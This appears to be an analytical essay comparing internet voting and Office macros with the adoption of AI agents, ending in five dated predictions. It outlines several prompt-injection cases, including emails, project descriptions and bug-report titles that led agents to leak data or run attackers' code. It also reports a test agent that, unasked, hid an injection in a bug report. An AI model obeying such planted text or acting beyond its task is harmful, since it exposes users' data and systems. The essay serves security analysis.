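Since July 2022, the new rules have allowed cantons to use only fully verifiable systems, in which voters can check their own votes and auditors can check the whole count. Each voter gets a sheet by post with a different code beside each choice. She votes on her phone or computer, the server sends back a code, and she compares it with the sheet. Malware that switched her vote would have to guess the code she expects. This protects her vote only if she compares the codes, and it doesn't hide the vote from her device.

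The federal government also commissions independent examinations of the system. The first, in April 2022, found it "significantly improved" but still in need of work, some of it substantial. Three cantons resumed online voting in June 2023, more than four years after the stop.

A Swiss canton now needs a temporary licence from the federal government to offer internet voting, and a separate authorisation from the Federal Chancellery for each vote, according to the Chancellery's announcements. After the failure in Basel-Stadt, the other three cantons reviewed their procedures and added safeguards before the Chancellery authorised them again. In Ontario, a municipal council must pass a by-law in the year before an election to authorise online voting, but it doesn't have to notify the province or get its permission.

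Publishing code helped to stop internet voting in Switzerland and the Netherlands, and outsiders found a weakness in Norway's published code too. In Ontario, councils had fewer such findings to react to because of secrecy. But Estonia has published its server code since 2013 and carried on with internet voting. Governments willing to publish may also be more willing to stop, so publication may be partly a sign of caution rather than its cause.

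### When the experts won

American computer scientists persuaded officials to give up paperless voting machines. After the disputed 2000 presidential election, Congress provided more than $3 billion for election improvements, and many counties bought touchscreen machines that stored votes only in memory. Computer scientists warned that nobody could recount these votes, and from 2003 they reported a series of serious flaws in the machines.

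A close race in Florida made the problem with paperless voting machines obvious. In November 2006, Sarasota County's machines recorded no vote for Congress from about 18,000 people who had voted in other contests. The winning margin was 369 votes. A confusing screen layout was the most likely cause, but with no paper ballots to check, a recount could only repeat the machines' totals. The next year, Florida's legislature voted to replace most of the state's paperless machines with paper ballots and scanners.

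Other states took longer. In 2016 about a fifth of American votes still had no paper record. Evidence of Russian interference that year added urgency and led to new federal funding. In 2019 a judge barred Georgia from using its paperless machines in future elections. By 2024 only about 2% of votes lacked a paper record.

The decisions were as decentralised as Ontario's, so local purchasing can't fully explain the spread of internet voting. The main difference was how much voters had to give up. A voter who marks a paper ballot and feeds it into a scanner still votes at the same polling place and gets a result the same night. Accessible machines that print a ballot could serve many voters with disabilities. The manufacturers could sell the replacements, so they had less reason to resist. Experts who oppose internet voting have to ask people to give up voting without leaving home, since even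 a postal ballot requires a trip to a mailbox.

The retreat also took more than fifteen years and cost a great deal of public money, even with a good substitute available.

### Who has barred AI agents

An employer can block an AI agent on its computers in an afternoon, without a council vote or a court case. Few employers publish these bans, and fewer announce when they relax them, so the known cases are even less representative than those for internet voting.

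In December 2025 Gartner, a technology research and advisory company, recommended that businesses block AI browsers "for now". It cited prompt injection and the danger of sending sensitive data to AI companies. Its analysts also worried that employees might have an agent complete their compulsory security training.

Some employers barred OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that spread quickly in early 2026. Valere, a software company, was one of them. Its head told Wired that the agent could reach clients' sensitive information if it got onto a developer's machine. About a week after the ban, he let a research team try it on an old computer cut off from the company's accounts, and gave them 60 days to look for a way to make it safe. Chinese authorities differed in their response to the agent, as neighbouring authorities in Niagara had over the technology they considered. In March, Bloomberg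 reported that Chinese authorities had warned government agencies and state-run companies, including the largest banks, against installing OpenClaw on office computers. Around the same time, a district of Shenzhen was offering subsidies to firms that built on it.

Websites can also have commercial reasons to refuse agents. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over its Comet browser, arguing that the agent shopped on customers' accounts without identifying itself and put their data at risk. Perplexity replied that the agent acted for the customer, who was entitled to use it, and accused Amazon of protecting its advertising. A judge ordered Perplexity to stop in March 2026, and an appeals court suspended the order soon afterwards. Amazon was developing its own shopping agents, so it didn't object to agents as such. A shop that blocks a rival's agent may well be right about security, but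 its refusal is weak evidence that security was the reason.

Most standards for agents are voluntary, like Canada's for online voting. No regulator enforces the six agencies' joint guidance of May 2026. The European Union's AI Act does legally require systems it classes as high-risk to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their behaviour, but an assistant isn't high-risk under the Act merely because it can read email and shop. Neither the guidance nor the Act sets an attack success rate above which a company may not sell an agent.

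## What the voting record predicts for AI agents

No authority has set a limit on how easily attackers may fool an agent, so buyers are deciding one by one, as Ontario's councils did with internet voting. The argument for expecting a similar outcome runs like this:

1. Experts agree that nobody can provide a guarantee the system needs.
2. People who adopt the system gain at once.
3. Its failures are hard to see or to trace to a cause.
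4. Many separate buyers decide, so no single refusal stops it.
5. Therefore adoption continues, and faults lead to patches and new suppliers, not to withdrawal.

Even for voting, the argument describes only a tendency. Norway, the Netherlands and New South Wales all stopped, but in each, one authority decided for everyone, so premise 4 didn't apply. The retreat from paperless voting machines in the United States is a better counterexample, because thousands of separate buyers gave them up. But those buyers had a substitute, and voters lost almost nothing in the switch. The argument therefore also needs the premise that giving up the system means giving up something people value. This is true of most agents, since no safer product will read a mailbox and act on what it finds.

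| Claim | Internet voting | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Experts agree that a guarantee is out of reach | Holds | Holds in part |
| Adopters gain at once | Holds | Holds |
| Failures are hard to see or attribute | Holds, except for outages | Holds in part |
| Purchasing is dispersed | Holds in Ontario and the US | Holds in part |
| Faults lead to patches and new suppliers, not withdrawal | Holds where purchasing is dispersed | Patches hold so far; new suppliers unclear |

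### Checking the premises

Expert agreement is strongest about general agents, which act on whatever strangers send. Willison (2026) summarises research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell that helps explain why. They found that a model identifies the source of text partly by its style, even when the developer's markers indicate a different source. Rewriting attacks to look less like the model's own reasoning cut their average success rate from 61% to 10%. The researchers expect defence to remain "whack-a-mole" until models can actually tell who is speaking.

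But some makers of AI agents now doubt that the problem is permanent. In August 2026 Anthropic published tests of "auto mode", in which a separate program approves or blocks each action of its coding agent, Claude Code. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, attempted 720 attacks across 72 scenarios, and none succeeded against three of Anthropic's newest models. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic wrote that the company should have called its post "defeating the lethal trifecta". The developers of VoteSecure, by contrast, have conceded that an infected phone defeats their system, and they cannot show a falling failure rate.

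Nineteen days after Willison wrote about those tests, he reported an attack by Johann Rehberger that worked about 80% of the time, by Rehberger's count. The agent downloaded and unpacked an archive, then ran harmless-looking code that loaded the attacker's file from it. In a few runs the agent noticed the malware and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the agent from doing so. A reader pointed out, and Willison accepted, that this wasn't strictly prompt injection because the model never obeyed a malicious instruction. That distinction might not matter to a customer whose computer was hijacked. The episode suggests that an agent's perfect score against one kind of attack is little evidence that it can resist related kinds.

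Adopters of agents do gain at once, and probably gain more than most online voters, who mainly save a trip.

Whether anyone notices a failure depends on what the attacker wants. The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies describes a purchasing agent with access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. When several agents share a task, it can also be hard to tell which one caused the error. Still, a supplier who doesn't get paid will eventually ask why, and investigators will have logs to read, whereas nobody in an election is waiting for a particular vote to arrive.

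Many customers buy agents separately, but only a few companies make them. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on most Claude Code plans. This changed the risk for many customers without a formal decision by any of them, such as the by-law a municipality passes to adopt internet voting. A maker can make a default stricter just as quickly.

Willison's notes for 2026 support the prediction about patches. In January a planted email made Superhuman's email assistant send an attacker the contents of dozens of private messages. In March PromptArmor reported that text at the bottom of a software project's description had made Snowflake's agent run an attacker's commands. In July Ayush Paul got Claude to spell out a user's name, city and employer, one link at a time, on his website. Each company fixed the flaw and kept its product in service. It is less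 clear whether customers change supplier, as most of Dominion's did in Ontario, because rival agents have the same kind of weakness.

### What agents have that elections lack

The most important difference between AI agents and internet voting is that people can often correct an agent's mistakes, unless it has leaked private messages. With a secret ballot, nobody can check the recorded vote against what the voter intended after it is cast.

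Someone has to notice the mistake first, and people are bad at this. Anthropic's August post also described a study of 1,053 paid developers. Partway through a session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of these commands. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it fits with the polling-place experiment in which few voters reported an altered printout. With AI agents, software can do the checking instead, because the user's request and the agent's action are both on record and can be compared. To check ballots the same way, software would have to know how the voter meant to vote.

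Makers and buyers can also restrict an agent one power at a time. To close the hole that Paul found, Anthropic stopped Claude from following links inside pages it had just fetched, and most users probably lost very little. David C cites a more general rule, from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model reads text from somebody, its powers should drop to what that person would be allowed to do. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have only a stranger's access. The six agencies recommend increasing an agent's access in stages and reducing it again after failures. Officials can't restrict an internet voting portal in the same way, because removing the return of marked ballots would remove internet voting itself.

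Makers of AI agents also learn faster than makers of voting systems. An Ontario voting portal faces a regular municipal election once every four years, while an agent's maker sees attacks all the time and can change the product within days. In February 2026, attackers who had 200 attempts at Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface got through 57.1% of the time even with safeguards on, according to VentureBeat. By July, Opus 5 had withstood every attack in its browser tests, according to The Decoder. The tests differ, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but there clearly was one.

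Amateurs now find these attacks difficult. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to extract a secret from his personal agent by emailing it, and about 6,000 attempts failed. But his agent ran on Opus 4.6, and attacks on that model succeeded more than half the time in Anthropic's own test. His result may therefore reflect the attackers' lack of skill or the narrowness of the task as much as the defence.

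Attackers are also improving. Underhill reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) that criminals are developing tools aimed at agents. They can also use models to write the attacks. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute was testing models on hacking exercises with some safety filters disabled and internet access enabled. One agent mistook an unrelated software project for part of the exercise and tried several tricks that nobody had asked for, including hiding a prompt injection in a bug report to catch any coding agent that read it. The institute says the attempts failed.

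Training on more attacks does not always help. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which extra training examples left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may repeat the same one many times, so a developer could overestimate how many kinds of attack its agent can resist.

The speed and scale of adoption make agents a greater concern than internet voting. Internet voting took years to spread among Ontario's councils, while OpenClaw, the open-source personal agent, collected more than 114,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within about two months, although stars measure interest rather than use.

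An attacker who fools one agent can also reach all of a product's customers. Cline, which makes a coding agent, used Claude to sort bug reports. The researcher Adnan Khan showed that the title of a bug report could make Claude install an attacker's program, which could then let the attacker get the keys for publishing new versions of Cline. The company was slow to act on his warning, and an anonymous attacker published his own version of Cline, which installed OpenClaw on users' machines. A thief with the same access could have done much more harm.

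### Office macros

Microsoft Office offers a test of the argument outside elections. A macro is a small program stored inside a document, usually to automate a repetitive job. *In the Beginning was the Word* (Krukov, 1996) explained that Word and Excel would run a macro with the right name, such as AutoOpen, as soon as somebody opened the file. A document from a stranger could therefore take control of the reader's computer. This was an early case of the confusion behind prompt injection, in which a system follows instructions hidden in material that people meant only to read.

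The first widespread macro virus, Concept, appeared in 1995. The Christian Science Monitor's *New Kind of Virus Riles Fanfare for Windows 95* reported that Microsoft had unwittingly sent it to hardware manufacturers on a CD-ROM. A Microsoft manager called the virus "a wake-up call", and the company promised a fix within the week. A year later Krukov surveyed the macro viruses in Word and Excel and predicted, "Users will not be properly protected". In March 1999 the Melissa virus spread through Word documents, mailing itself to the first 50 people in each victim's address book. It disrupted about a million email accounts, and the FBI estimated that the cleanup cost as much as $80 million.

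Antivirus companies learned to detect macro viruses, and Office began to show a warning before running macros. But people clicked through the warnings. In TechTarget's *Microsoft disables VBA macros by default*, Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of security flaws, said history had shown that users will click on any warning.

*Throwback Thursday* (Martin, 2016) reports that Microsoft added an option to Office 2016 to block macros in files from the internet, at a time when macro malware was increasing again. The option was off unless an administrator or a determined user turned it on. In February 2022, Microsoft announced that it would block such macros by default, a change that Ducklin, in *Office macro security*, loosely described as 20 years in coming. Microsoft withdrew the change about 20 weeks later after complaints from customers, many of whom shared working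 files through cloud storage that Office treated as the internet, and restored it two weeks after that.

According to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*, Windows attaches a label to files that arrive from the internet. Office blocks the macros in a labeled file unless it comes from a trusted place or publisher. The warning no longer has a button to enable them, so a user who still wants to run them must open the file's properties and remove the label. The change reached the main version of Office on 27 July 2022, almost 27 years after Concept. It reached Microsoft Project only in August 2024, and it doesn't apply to Office on a Mac.

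Attackers switched methods before most customers had the protection. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* found that the use of macros in attackers' email campaigns fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022, the month before the block's main release. Campaigns using shortcuts and container files, such as disk images, rose by nearly 175% over the same period. Some containers could keep the label off a document inside.

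The history of macros supports the conclusion of the argument from voting but undermines two of its premises. Macro viruses were easy to see and one company controlled the product, yet neither fact led to a quick correction. As with internet voting, customers benefited from macros every day and would have lost something by giving them up. If that is enough to keep a risky product in use, agents may not be very different, even with better logs and a handful of powerful makers.

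A defender of agents could fairly answer that people remember macros because the delay was so long. Adobe withdrew Flash Player, a browser add-on with a poor security record, at the end of 2020, but by then browsers could do most of what Flash had done. Its users had a substitute, as American counties did when they gave up paperless voting machines. David C offers SQL injection as another comparison. Attackers used it most around 2010, more than a decade after its discovery, and it took ten years of breaches before better defaults made it rare. Software makers eventually changed a default in both the macro and SQL cases, and people kept using documents and databases.

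Agents are harder to fix than macros in one respect. A spreadsheet is still readable after Office has disabled its macros, because the program and the figures are separate parts of the file. An agent that has to act on a letter can't discard the letter's instructions and keep the rest. Microsoft had a simple rule for macros that would have worked reasonably well, though it delayed applying it. Nobody has an equally simple rule for general agents.

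### Shopping, company email and government systems

Shopping is the agent task least like voting. It most resembles online banking, because the buyer sees the charge, knows what she asked for, and can usually return the goods or dispute the payment. If agents only shopped, with a spending limit and no access to email, the voting record would predict little about them. A dishonest page could still steer the buyer towards a worse product at a higher price without her knowing, but this could also happen before agents.

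Company email most resembles Office macros. Businesses can't stop opening messages from outside, the useful feature and the dangerous one are closely connected, and an administrator can restrict both if colleagues tolerate it. The resemblance grew closer in July 2026, when Håkon Måløy showed that hidden instructions in a Word document could make Microsoft's Copilot copy them into the next document it helped to write, from which they could spread again. Microsoft had 144 days' notice before he published, but Willison found no protection that covered attacks of this kind in general. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode also resembles the 2016 macro option because it is a strict limit that ordinary software enforces and customers have to turn on.

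A government agent that drafts routine letters carries about the same risk as one in a company. An agent with access to intelligence files or a power grid is closer to voting, because the likely attacker is another state, which would want to stay hidden and could wait years for the right moment. A clean record would therefore be weak evidence of safety. The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive material, and they put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. The AI Now Institute goes further and considers agents unfit for national security and critical infrastructure, even with a person supervising. It also notes that the United States is speeding up its use of AI in defence and intelligence. Officials are again adopting a system faster than specialists advise, although,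 unlike election offices, they can at least have somebody check the decisions later.

### Five predictions

Willison predicted that in 2026 coding agents would suffer a security failure on the scale of the Challenger disaster. In May, after the attack on Cline, he wrote that it still hadn't happened, and in August he said he would "dearly like to be proved wrong" by the end of the year. David C warned, without giving a date, that if developers build AI into most applications without planning for prompt injection, a wave of breaches like the one from SQL injection may follow.

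The following predictions are inferences from the record of internet voting and Office macros.

1. **No major maker gives up an agent because of prompt injection by 31 December 2027.** The makers in question are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. If one of them withdraws a generally available agent for more than three months and gives injection as the main reason, the prediction is wrong. A shorter pause wouldn't count, nor would a product that failed for lack of customers. Both records point the same way here, which makes this the safest of the five.

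2. **Criminals carry out a large theft by prompt injection by 31 December 2027.** "Large" means money or private data taken from at least 10,000 customers of one product. The prediction fails if no company, court or government agency has confirmed such a theft by then. It could easily fail, because the newest models resist attack much better than those of 2025 and ordinary phishing still works. The case for it is that criminals are building the tools while people connect agents to more accounts.

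3. **Lockdown Mode stays off by default for personal ChatGPT accounts until at least 31 December 2027.** OpenAI would refute this by turning it on for everyone, or by making an equally strict limit the default. Microsoft took six years to make its macro block the default, and Lockdown Mode removes more of what customers pay for. A much better design that costs users little could prove this wrong in a welcome way.

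4. **Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises by 31 December 2028 to repay ordinary subscribers for losses from prompt injection.** Published terms containing such a promise would refute the prediction. They would also be better evidence of security than another benchmark score, since the maker would be staking its own money on its measurements. No vendor could sensibly make the equivalent promise about altered votes, because nobody could establish when to pay.

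5. **Buyers keep setting stricter limits than courts, regulators or insurers do until 31 December 2028.** Some employers have already barred agents from their computers. The prediction fails if a court or regulator in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom orders a maker to withdraw an agent, or to disable one of its main functions, because of prompt injection. It also fails if a large insurer publicly refuses to cover businesses that let agents read outside email. Insurers are the likeliest to prove it wrong, since they can act without a new law and, unlike anyone who might insure an election, can count what a failure cost.
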